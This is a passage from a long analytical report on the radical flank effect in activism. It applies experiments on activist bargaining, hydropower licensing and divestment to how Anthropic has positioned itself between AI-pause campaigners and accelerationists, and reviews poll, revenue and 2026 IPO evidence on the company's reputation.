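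A separate panel of 183 people played a version of Stryker that could spend different amounts against the two firms. They could spend up to $30 on each campaign, but PrivacyPlus would have to provide anything above the first $10. On average, they spent about $12 against Adcom and $21 against Tracker. Twenty-nine people spent nothing against Adcom, while only three spent nothing against Tracker. Participants who rated privacy as more important spent less against Adcom, so the leniency did not come from indifference to the cause.

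People playing the firms seem to have expected this favouritism, at least from PrivacyPlus. Adcom players offered less on average than Tracker players, and both offered $8 to $14 less than the model predicts for firms that expect no favouritism. The participants never met online, so Baron, Neale and Rao simulated the game by drawing one player at random for each role and combining their choices. PrivacyPlus chose Adcom in more than half of the simulated games, despite Adcom's lower offers. Stryker's leniency worked slightly against Adcom here, because Tracker faced the bigger threat and so offered more for protection.

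This is the closest available evidence that activists go easier on a firm that regulates itself. Both kinds of activist favoured the self-regulating firm, and it had to promise less than its competitor.

The result is fragile, though, because people on Mechanical Turk are not activists and have not spent years arguing with the firm they are negotiating with. Baron, Neale and Rao intended the experiment to measure favouritism within their model and did not present it as a test of the theory. The experiment provides less evidence that bigger threats produce bigger offers, because they removed anyone whose offer fell as the threat rose.

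If PrivacyPlus had benefited from looking mild beside Stryker, participants' choices should have depended on how extreme they thought the two groups were. These perceptions had no detectable effect on which firm PrivacyPlus players chose or how much they gave to Stryker. Participants responded mainly to the payoffs, as one might expect of people whose pay depended on them. Those who gave their opinions of invented protest groups in other experiments had no such incentive, so the two kinds of experiment don't contradict each other.

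### Why moderates might pay for radicals

If Stryker's threat raises the offers PrivacyPlus receives, PrivacyPlus has a reason to pay for a bigger threat. In the experiment, PrivacyPlus could contribute nothing, $10 or $20. The table shows the resulting harm and offers when neither activist group favours a firm.

| Contribution to Stryker | Harm threatened | Offer to PrivacyPlus | Offer minus contribution | Both groups' gains minus contribution |
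|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $50 | $50 | $80 |
| $10 | $45 | $65 | $55 | $100 |
| $20 | $52 | $72 | $52 | $104 |

PrivacyPlus should contribute $10 if it cares only about what it achieves itself, and $20 if it cares about total privacy, including what Stryker extracts from the other firm. For the same reason, a donor who funds both groups and wants as much privacy as possible would move $20 from the cooperative group to the confrontational one.

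Half of the PrivacyPlus players gave $10, 17 per cent gave $20 and 32 per cent gave nothing. Those who said they cared about what both groups achieved gave $11.20 on average, compared with $4.70 among those who cared only about their own results. Many people therefore saw that the threat was useful to them, although this was not in their instructions.

There is less evidence that real donors reason this way. Baron, Neale and Rao mention the Tides Foundation, which in 2013 gave $97,000 to RAN and more than $100,000 each to EDF and Greenpeace. The foundation may have planned to fund both a threat and a way out of it, but the grants are also consistent with a general interest in forest conservation and a large number of applicants.

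An earlier model, in Baron's *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (2012), implies that a good record helps a firm most when the confrontational group is too weak to make firms give in. In that case, the cooperative group chooses the responsible firm, and the confrontational group campaigns against a profit-maximising one. If the threat is strong enough to make any firm give in, the cooperative group has no preference between firms.

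That is probably the case in AI, since no campaign group seems close to making a frontier company stop. Under the same model, however, rejectionists would concentrate on Anthropic's less cautious competitors.

### When a regulator decides

Many companies also depend on officials. Grandy and Hiatt studied 778 applications to license hydroelectric facilities in the United States between 1987 and 2019. A federal commission grants the licences, but a state can delay or block one by refusing to certify that the project meets state water quality standards. The average wait was 1,695 days, or more than four and a half years.

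Activists opposed some of these projects with formal objections and some with protests, and about 12 per cent of the applications faced both at some stage. Grandy and Hiatt treat formal objections as the moderate tactic and protests as the radical one. They asked whether protests made formal objections more or less effective, and expected the answer to depend on the regulator's discretion, meaning its freedom to interpret and apply the law.

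Grandy and Hiatt measured officials' discretion using state laws that protect private property from regulation. An official in a state with many such laws has less discretion because he has to check whether a decision would unfairly deprive an owner of the use of their land. An existing index combines 20 of these laws into a score, with more weight on the stricter ones. As a check, Grandy and Hiatt also counted the state agencies involved in licensing, which ranged from one to seven, reasoning that an agency that shares a decision with six others has little discretion.

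Their statistical model estimates how much each factor lengthens or shortens the wait for a licence. It also accounts for project size, the firm's experience, the party in power and other differences.

| Regulators' discretion | Estimated effect of facing both tactics | In days, on an average wait | Rough 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 per cent longer | 1,526 more | 25 to 189 per cent longer |
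| Low | 33 per cent shorter | 560 fewer | 4 to 53 per cent shorter |

Across all the applications, the combination had no statistically clear effect. Protests may have helped the moderates in some states and hurt them in others, but someone who ignored discretion would have concluded that protests made little difference. Counting agencies instead of property laws gave the same pattern.

Grandy and Hiatt attribute the delays to the regulator's fear for its reputation. An official with wide discretion can't claim that the law forced him to approve a dam. Protests draw attention to his choice and make him look incompetent or too close to industry. He can't give the protesters what they want, which may be no dam at all, but he can meet the demands in the formal objections and hope the protesters lose interest.

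An official with little discretion can blame the legislators who wrote the law. The legislators have less to fear from the protesters, who are usually a small part of the electorate, and can dismiss everyone who opposes the dam as an extremist. Moderates then lose influence because they appear to be allied with the extremists. Grandy and Hiatt give the example of politicians who used arson attacks on abortion clinics to discredit the whole anti-abortion movement, including its moderate organisations.

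This second explanation accounts more easily for protests having no effect than for licences arriving sooner. The model also estimates the effects of objections and protests separately, and in low-discretion states objections alone slowed approval. The 33 per cent is therefore relative to the wait expected from adding the separate effects together, and doesn't mean that a dam that draws protests gets its licence sooner than one that faces no opposition. When Grandy and Hiatt looked only at applications that faced objections, they again found that protests shortened the wait where discretion was low.

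That estimate probably rests on few projects. If 12 per cent of the 187 applications in the low-discretion group faced both tactics, that is about 22. The dams that protesters choose to target may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

If the finding is right, radicals can help a company without making it look good, even by comparison. The dam builders gained because officials lumped the moderates in with the protesters. An AI company could gain in the same way if legislators grew tired of predictions of catastrophe and stopped listening to people who wanted compulsory audits.

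In exploratory work, Grandy and Hiatt found that opponents were less able to delay a licence when the company had dealt early with the concerns of regulators and moderate groups, though the study has no example as direct as Adcom, a firm with better standards than its competitors. *Strategy beyond Markets* (2016) similarly argues that businesses in general can regulate themselves to make challenges from activists and politicians less likely.

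### Where the gains go

Staples made a concession to a moderate group, and the dam builders in low-discretion states seem to have got their licences faster. Radical pressure can also lead an industry to write its own rules. Baron, Neale and Rao describe how RAN targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in creating the Equator Principles, a set of standards for such projects. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries were following them. Supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, put pressure on American timber companies, whose trade association then helped to create a rival scheme with its own standards.

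Whether those are victories for the activists or for the industry depends on how strict the standards are and what would have happened otherwise. An industry scheme would be a poor result for the activists if it persuaded a government not to impose tougher rules it had been about to introduce, but it may be the best they could get if the government was going to do nothing.

Industry can also benefit when campaigning fails to persuade people. *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs* (Espinosa and Treich, 2021) compared moderate messages, that farms should treat animals better and people should eat less meat, with radical ones, that all use of animals is wrong. The study measured participants' beliefs about common justifications for eating meat, as well as actions such as donating to an animal charity, signing a petition against intensive farming and subscribing to a newsletter about plant-based diets.

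The messages changed beliefs in a way that should have increased donations and signatures. But people also resisted being told what to do, which psychologists call reactance, and this outweighed the effect of the new beliefs. A message could therefore persuade people of part of the case against meat producers without leading more of them to donate or sign. The study compares the two messages with each other and doesn't test whether hearing the radical one makes people more receptive to the moderate one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who change their beliefs about AI will act on them.

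The debate over fossil-fuel divestment seems to have mainly benefited policy ideas. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org urged universities, pension funds and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, Schifeling and Hoffman (2019) used software to trace topics through 42,000 news articles published between 2011 and 2015. They summarise the results in The Conversation, in *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*. They found that the campaign, which was meant to hurt fossil-fuel companies by stigmatising them, affected the terms of the debate more than finances.

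As news coverage of divestment grew, so did coverage of milder proposals that used the same financial language. In University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman says that few journalists had previously written about cap-and-trade, which limits emissions and lets companies trade permits, or about stranded assets, investments that could lose their value if governments restrict fossil fuels. These ideas then became mainstream. The study can't show that divestment caused all of this, because preparations for the 2015 Paris climate conference took place in the same years and would have increased coverage of climate policy anyway.

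A policy idea can gain ground without any particular organisation benefiting. Demands for a moratorium on AI, for example, might lead journalists to write about licences, liability or limits on computing power. Anthropic would benefit if its own proposals were among the ideas that became respectable, but it would be worse off if the newly respectable idea was a licence it might fail to get.

### Bargaining with people who want the company to stop

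The private politics model fits Anthropic better than the civil rights studies do in one respect, because it assumes that the self-regulating firm is a target of activists and has its own interests. Several of the model's other assumptions are doubtful for AI.

Stryker counts stronger privacy protections as a success and leaves PrivacyPlus's partner alone. Rejectionists may see little value in extra safeguards and may refuse to stop campaigning in exchange for them. If Stryker attacked both firms, partnering with PrivacyPlus would not reduce the harm to a firm, so a firm would offer at most the $20 that the endorsement is worth, down from the $50 it offers when partnership brings protection. Rejectionists who never reward a concession could therefore reduce what moderate groups can get from firms.

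A partner may still protect a company from public disapproval. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, until the relationship broke down in 2009. During that time, the Animal Rights Militia attacked two McDonald's outlets in California. According to Baron, Neale and Rao, PETA's cooperation shielded the company from public disapproval but not from the militants. An AI company that works with respected safety researchers might likewise reassure customers and legislators without satisfying any rejectionists.

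Firms make high offers in the game because two of them compete for one partner. If Anthropic were the only frontier company that wanted a safety group's endorsement, it could offer less. It is also uncertain how much of a threat campaigners pose to a frontier developer. Grandy and Hiatt suggest that companies that sell directly to consumers may be more exposed to this pressure than those that sell to other businesses, and a frontier developer may do both. Campaigners may find its employees easier to reach than its customers.

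The hydropower results apply to AI only where an official can withhold something a company needs. If a company can train a model without a licence, protesters can't get a regulator to delay the training. If Grandy and Hiatt's reasoning holds for AI, elected politicians who make the decisions may dismiss moderate critics along with radical ones. But Grandy and Hiatt note an exception early in policymaking, when protests can put an issue on the agenda. AI policy may still be at that stage in many places.

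The activists' favouritism towards the self-regulating firm is probably the hardest part of the experiment to apply to AI. Adcom's privacy policy was real and had cost it $10, and nobody in the experiment had reason to call it a sham. Critics of Anthropic dispute whether its safeguards limit it much. Some also think a careful reputation makes a dangerous project look acceptable, which would be a reason to campaign harder against Anthropic than against its competitors.

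In the model, that would reverse part of Adcom's advantage. If Stryker raises its threat against Adcom from $30 to $45 but leaves its threat against Tracker at $30, Adcom offers PrivacyPlus $10 more, Tracker offers $5 more, and PrivacyPlus becomes more likely to choose Adcom. Adcom ends up worse off relative to Tracker, and PrivacyPlus gets a stricter policy from whichever firm it picks. Rejectionists who singled out the cautious developer could thus push it towards stricter safeguards, provided a moderate group was there to ask for them and the rejectionists would ease off once the developer agreed.

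## Has Anthropic presented itself as the middle position?

In the privacy game, a moderate group stood between the two firms and their harshest critic. In the argument about Anthropic, the company holds that middle position. It is hard to find out whether legislators see Anthropic that way, but easier to check how its leaders have described their position. People were already arguing about this in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

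### The quarrel over the first policy

Anthropic's policy sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they might be. The company named test results that would move it to the third level, which required enough security that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model and even a state would find the theft expensive. It also promised to define the fourth level before building anything beyond the third. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, praised these commitments, partly because they made a pause more likely if the company couldn't add safeguards quickly enough. Christiano had helped develop the idea and ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that was promoting such policies.

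Connor Leahy, who headed the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work) to stop. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they accused many people in AI safety of lying by praising responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in public while privately agreeing that progress should stop. They wrote that these people expected to lose influence if they made a more extreme demand.

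Two of their complaints were about positioning. They said Anthropic's Dario Amodei had used the RSP to frame a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that ARC had described its own proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

The first complaint is accurate almost to the word. In *EP 82* of The Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast episode of 6 October 2023, Amodei began the part about the RSP by describing two extremes. One was to build and release things as fast as possible. The other was to find the technology really scary, and its most extreme version was to stop building, either indefinitely or for a set period. He added that "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either". A commenter transcribed the remark under *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger.

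Leahy and Alfour left out that Amodei had expressed some sympathy for the frightened side, and that he had used the word "either" to reject the other extreme too. But Amodei also described the frightened side's extreme more broadly than he might have. He included a pause "for some specified period of time", which covered the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

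ARC had written that RSPs offered a potential middle ground between people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and seek moratoriums, and people who think it is too early to worry about catastrophe. This is close to what Leahy and Alfour reported, although thinking it is too early to worry isn't quite the same as wanting to do nothing. ARC put moratorium supporters at one end of a range, but Amodei was the one who used the word "extreme".

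It can be hard to tell how much a phrase like "middle ground" implies. In the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, someone friendly with the accused organisations argued that calling a policy a pragmatic middle ground doesn't mean there is nothing better. Another commenter replied that the wording suggested a pause wasn't worth discussing, and that ARC couldn't call a course pragmatic without comparing its risks with those of the alternatives. The first commenter then softened their position slightly, saying the phrase didn't "strongly imply" this and ARC should have noted that its conclusion wasn't obvious.

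### What the accused replied

Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and pointed to his post from the week before. It says that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. He didn't want such a pause to be the only option, because it would be costly and politically difficult. He also says that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. In his view, a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but people could still reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not "responsible".

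One of the main advocates of the middle ground had openly said that something close to one of the extremes would be safer, if the world could agree on it. A legislator who read his post would not have concluded that moratorium supporters were cranks, though she might have if she had only heard Amodei on the podcast.

Part of the disagreement was about what a pause means. Under Leahy and Alfour's post, the commenter friendly with the accused organisations pointed out that chips and algorithms could keep improving even if large training runs stopped, so a useful pause might mean asking chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. Christiano worried that if only the West paused, AI development might move to places with looser rules, and that developers might catch up quickly after the pause by using the hardware that had accumulated in the meantime. Someone with these doubts can prefer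 RSPs to the proposed pauses without concealing anything.

Two ARC employees objected to the accusation itself. One said that Leahy and Alfour had presented very little evidence of bad faith. The other, Eric Neyman, asked whether they were connected to ControlAI, then an anonymous campaign against RSPs. ControlAI had hired a truck to drive around London's Parliament Square showing a video in which Christiano gave his estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The back of the truck carried the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". ControlAI's website later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. Leahy and Alfour may have been right about the framing, but they were connected to the campaign through a colleague.

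On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Alfour also published the post, a commenter compared RSPs to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, as long as she doesn't misrepresent what she wants. This is a good response to the charge of lying but not to the complaint about Amodei, because someone campaigning for $15 doesn't need to call $20 extreme.

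Another commenter wondered whether most people at the safety organisations believed that all progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Alfour had mistaken ordinary disagreement for secret dishonesty. A third saw some value in the "radical flank effect" and thought Leahy and Alfour were providing a somewhat radical flank, but also considered a halt the most reasonable position. Readers were therefore applying the theory to the dispute as it happened.

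### Who was in the middle?

In 2023 the middle position was a type of policy, the responsible scaling policy, which the nonprofit ARC and Anthropic recommended together. ARC was independent of Anthropic and wanted more than Anthropic had promised, though it was not a campaign group in the ordinary sense. ARC's Paul Christiano listed what he thought was missing from Anthropic's policy, including effective independent oversight of changes to it, since Anthropic could revise it with its own board's approval. He also wanted outside pressure on other developers to do at least as much as Anthropic.

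If ARC was the moderate, Anthropic was the firm that had signed up to its programme, as Staples had with an environmental group. The radicals might then have made ARC's requests harder for other developers to refuse. But a legislator may not distinguish between the nonprofit that designs a policy and the company that first adopts it. Leahy and Alfour thought the arrangement helped companies keep building while appearing responsible, and complained that Christiano's policies were "being used to safety-wash scaling".

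Credibility can also pass from the company to the radicals. A commenter under Leahy and Alfour's post argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had made the pair's job far easier, because campaigners could quote the leaders of top AI companies on the danger. If Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, their executives might have dismissed the subject as science fiction. Others replied that distinguished scientists would have raised the alarm anyway once AI systems became impressive. Neither side can prove its case, but PauseAI and ControlAI can show sceptical politicians a chief executive's own warnings, and the argument about Anthropic leaves this out.

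### Statements that don't fit

Anthropic set out its position in a post called "Core Views on AI Safety" in March 2023, months before the quarrel. A commenter on *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* points out that the company wrote there that halting AI progress might prove necessary. The company also warned that the worst scenarios "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created", which is very close to what rejectionists think about the present. The commenter contrasts the post with Amodei's later statement that he is not at all an advocate of pausing the technology and doesn't think a pause is possible.

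Anthropic wrote in its first RSP that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk. The company has since weakened this position, as a later commenter on Hubinger's post noted. But in October 2023, when Amodei was presenting the RSP as an alternative to a pause, the policy implied that Anthropic might have to pause alone.

Hubinger went further than his employer, Anthropic. He worked for three years at MIRI, which now argues for a halt, before joining Anthropic and helping to draft the RSP. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he praised pause advocacy for building public support for regulation but said it lacked a coherent policy position. He thought campaigners should decide what conditions must be met for a pause to end and try to get them into RSPs.

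A critic told Hubinger that his post and those of ARC and Anthropic seemed to ask people not to listen to moratorium supporters and to trust the industry to find the pragmatic middle ground. Hubinger replied that he was really happy to see people pushing for strong demands and wanted to help make them more concrete. Under Leahy and Alfour's post, he wrote that he would "absolutely press" a magic button that would stop progress towards artificial general intelligence for 50 years, but he didn't think it was very important for everyone else to say so publicly.

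These examples make it hard to claim that Anthropic has always pushed the radicals away. But Hubinger was writing on a specialist forum where many readers already shared his fears, while Amodei was speaking on a podcast about technology and business. A company can look sympathetic to radicals in one place and distant from them in another without anyone planning it, because employees differ. Amodei's own emphasis also seems to have varied. A commenter under Leahy and Alfour's post noted that Amodei had implied a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe on a podcast but left this out of his Senate testimony.

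Amodei did take the RSP to governments, at Britain's summit in November 2023. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* were about the policy, and their audience was much closer to the legislator in the argument than a forum's readers were.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

By mid-2025, some people were calling Amodei himself a doomer. Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025) introduced him as a guest who had come to rebut them. He had recently warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

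In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) applies the word to others and asks readers to "avoid doomerism". By this he means both the belief that catastrophe is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling, and thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

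He blames them for a good deal. He says a backlash was inevitable and the issue was bound to become polarised and therefore gridlocked. In 2025 and 2026, politicians were thinking more about the opportunities of AI than its risks, although the real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

Amodei's proposals are deliberately modest. He wants companies to take voluntary measures and encourage others to do the same. He thinks governments will have to act to some extent, but with simple rules that impose no more burden than necessary, because regulation can destroy economic value, coerce people who may be right to be sceptical, or backfire. He also thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be needed, but for now he wants limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports stricter ones.

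This again presents a middle position, but criticizes the worried side more firmly than in 2023. Amodei describes a negative radical flank effect, in which extreme campaigners discredited a cause he shares and made sensible regulation harder to pass. This is the opposite of the argument that radicals help Anthropic's reputation. The two accounts could both be true, since campaigners might make a law less likely to pass while making Anthropic look good by comparison. But if Amodei believes his own account, he doesn't see the radicals as helpful.

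### "Asymmetric bothsidesism"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the middle position in Amodei's essay is a false one. He calls the essay an attempt to look like "a sensible middle ground that everyone can agree upon". A middle position is only sensible if the two sides are roughly comparable, and he thinks they are not. He sees people making logical arguments about a real danger on one side, and a coordinated effort by economic interests on the other. Some of those interests, he says, talk about AI in far more religious terms than any campaigner does, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who called it the Philosopher's Stone.

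Mowshowitz also disputes who caused the backlash. He mainly blames those interests, but also the passage of time, because people saw that they hadn't died yet and concluded that the warnings were overblown. He thinks the worried side did make mistakes, including the 2023 pause letter and some proposed laws that would have applied to AI systems that were too small. Neither he nor Amodei measures what caused the backlash, and their explanations are compatible.

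Mowshowitz thinks any honest description of powerful AI will resemble science fiction, and he notes that Amodei opens his own essay with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*. His most practical complaint is about the call for surgical rules. He says Anthropic has used similar arguments against proposals that were already surgical, including SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

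Other critics focused on how the label affects people with serious arguments. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued at length that such labels and dismissals are unacceptable, and objected that the essay doesn't address the arguments of people who are more worried. Greenblatt also found the essay short-sighted because it deals with AI about as capable as a "country of geniuses" and contains little about what would come after. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized the essay's conclusion, and Mowshowitz broadly agrees with them. As he describes it, Amodei reaffirms that Anthropic will keep racing, on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless, and rules out doing very much about it.

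Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, discussed the essay in Liron Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. One part of the episode is about an "inevitability" strawman, and another is headed with the claim that Amodei is shifting the Overton window (the range of policies people can propose without losing respectability) in the wrong direction. The argument about Anthropic is usually that radicals widen this range and a moderate benefits, whereas the criticism in the heading is that the moderate is narrowing it again.

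### The case for Anthropic

If someone thinks that AI could be catastrophic, that competitors will build it whatever he does, and that careful developers can make it safer, he will consider the enthusiasts reckless and a moratorium unrealistic. An honest description of his views will sound as though he is placing himself in the middle. Mowshowitz, who dislikes the framing, calls the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements and work. Someone who had chosen the middle for its advantages would probably have moved when the political mood changed so much between 2023 and 2026. If anything, Amodei has since moved towards the worried side, with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026.

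Criticising a weak argument is also different from exploiting it. If some campaigners claimed more than they knew, supporters of regulation have good reason to say so, because a legislator who hears a bad argument for a rule may stop listening before she hears a better one. A critic who also answers the better arguments for the same conclusion is less likely to be exploiting the weak one. Amodei acknowledges that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years, but his passage on doomerism leaves open whether a sober person could support a moratorium, which is the gap Greenblatt objects to.

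A third possibility, between sincerity and opportunism, is that Amodei was protecting Anthropic from guilt by association with the radicals. He had spent part of 2025 answering people who called him a doomer, so he had reason to show that he wasn't one. Mowshowitz suspects that he used the phrase "quasi-religious" partly to distance himself from similar attacks. He would need to do this only if the radicals were a danger to Anthropic's reputation. But he would have used the same words in the essay whether he was trying to gain from the contrast with the radicals or to avoid being lumped in with them.

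### What readers made of it

Readers recognised this positioning. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* says that Amodei presents himself as the "adult in the room" and tries to find a middle path between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. Mowshowitz links to a summary of Amodei's essay, with about 3 million views, that also cast him as the reasonable one between two extremes.

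The campaigners Leahy and Alfour say that in 2023 people often told them they were a minority and that there was an acceptable way to keep building more powerful AI. They also say that AI companies used Amodei's framing against them in conversations with others. If this is accurate, the framing made it harder to argue for a halt. This wouldn't show that anybody came to trust Anthropic more, and Leahy and Alfour had an interest in blaming the RSP for their difficulties.

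Amodei has placed himself between two extremes at least twice, in October 2023 and January 2026, and people outside his circle noticed. But a library's description of how he presents himself covers only what he attempted, not whether it worked, and a view count doesn't show what 3 million people thought of Anthropic before and after they read the summary. Even if they did think better of the company, they may have been responding to what Amodei said about the risks rather than to the comparison with doomers.

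Mowshowitz wrote that he was "pretty sick of" the attempt to look like the sensible middle, but that the essay had, overall, slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic.

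## Has Anthropic's standing risen because of its radical critics?

Claiming the reasonable middle doesn't necessarily improve a company's reputation. Between late 2025 and late 2026, many more people heard of Anthropic and many more businesses paid for Claude, its family of AI models. It is less clear that people came to trust the company more. A limited search found no rise in any measure of its standing for which an action by radical critics was the most likely cause.

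### Better known, but not clearly more trusted

In a November 2025 poll on views of technology firms, a fictional firm scored about as well as Anthropic, according to The Washington Post's *Anthropic’s fight with the Pentagon made Claude hugely popular* (2026). *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that 47 per cent of 2,187 registered voters surveyed in March 2026 said they had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74 per cent for OpenAI and 1.8 per cent for Moros, an invented company. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51 per cent of 1,690 adults had heard of Claude and 90 per cent had heard of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Verasight asked about the product and Alvarez and colleagues asked about the company, so the two results can't show whether awareness grew between March and June.

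Polls on public opinion of Anthropic give conflicting results. The table includes The Harris Poll's reputation ranking of America's 100 most visible companies, published by Axios (2026). The other results come from a voter survey in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), and brand tracking in YouGov's *How does ChatGPT compare to other AI brands among Americans*.

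| Source | Who answered | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2026 | Americans | Reputation rank out of 100 | 15th | 68th |
| Veleonis, 2–4 May 2026 | 1,566 registered voters | Net view of the chief executive | −33 (Amodei) | −51 (Altman) |
| The News International, August 2026 | Americans aged 18 to 34 | Distrust the chief executive to act responsibly with AI | Over 75 per cent | About 70 per cent |
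| YouGov | People aware of each brand | General impression of the chatbot | 15.2 | 22.4 |

Anthropic does better than OpenAI on the first two measures and worse on the last two. The Harris result is by far the most favorable, but Anthropic first entered that ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to compare it with. Veleonis, a consultancy, found that voters on balance viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. The two results may differ because different people answered. If Harris mainly asked people who already knew Anthropic, those respondents probably used AI more than the average voter does.

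The Veleonis survey asked voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. This comes close to measuring the reputation at issue. Google led with 10 per cent, so Anthropic had at most that, and 59 per cent chose none or were unsure. Few voters regard Anthropic as the cautious developer, though people who follow AI closely may.

Trust in the AI industry as a whole was low to begin with. In a survey Anthropic commissioned in November and December 2025, 15 per cent of 51,993 Americans trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how to build and use the technology, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

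### Customers and recruits

The evidence of growth is much stronger among businesses. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites purchasing data from the payments company Ramp. Of the organisations that paid for generative AI, 56 per cent used Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29 per cent a year earlier, while 84 per cent used OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times that of the same months in 2025, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

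Consumers' preferences changed less. YouGov asked Americans who had used generative AI in the past month which tool they liked or preferred using most (*U.S. AI brand rankings 2026*, 2026). Between February and July, 6.1 per cent chose Claude and 33.7 per cent chose ChatGPT. Claude's share rose by only 0.8 points over that period, while Google Gemini's rose by 6.8.

The investor Roy Bahat told The Washington Post in March 2026 that Anthropic "wins the vibe check with talent" that month. A limited search found no figures on how many people applied to Anthropic, accepted its offers or turned down its competitors. The company grew quickly, to about 5,300 employees by the end of September, but it would have hired many people whatever its reputation.

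### What Anthropic tells investors about its reputation

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. In its opening pages, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. It also warns that failing to manage safety risks could harm the company's brand, business and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly calls safety central to the company's brand and says that a failure could damage the trust of business customers.

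Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, but it has reason to care what consumers think. In its prospectus, it calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026), meaning that people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. Someone who switches from ChatGPT out of anger at OpenAI could therefore be worth far more to Anthropic than one subscription.

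Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and hurt Anthropic too, despite its good name (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). In the terms of the flank experiments, Anthropic fears assimilation with its competitors.

These statements show that Anthropic's managers think reputation affects sales, but none gives a dollar value for the effect. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the warning about political backlash in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that the danger is large.

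### The share offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares and its seven founders sold more than 23 million. At that price, the roughly 980 million shares were worth $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the founders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, which brings the total to the reported figure of more than $107 billion.

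Anthropic's reported value ranges from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, mainly because reports use different share prices and count different shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives both values at the close of the first day of trading. The other rows scale those two figures by the share price.

| Share price | Existing shares only | With shares promised to employees |
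|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer) | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50 (opening) | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| $97.17 (close) | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

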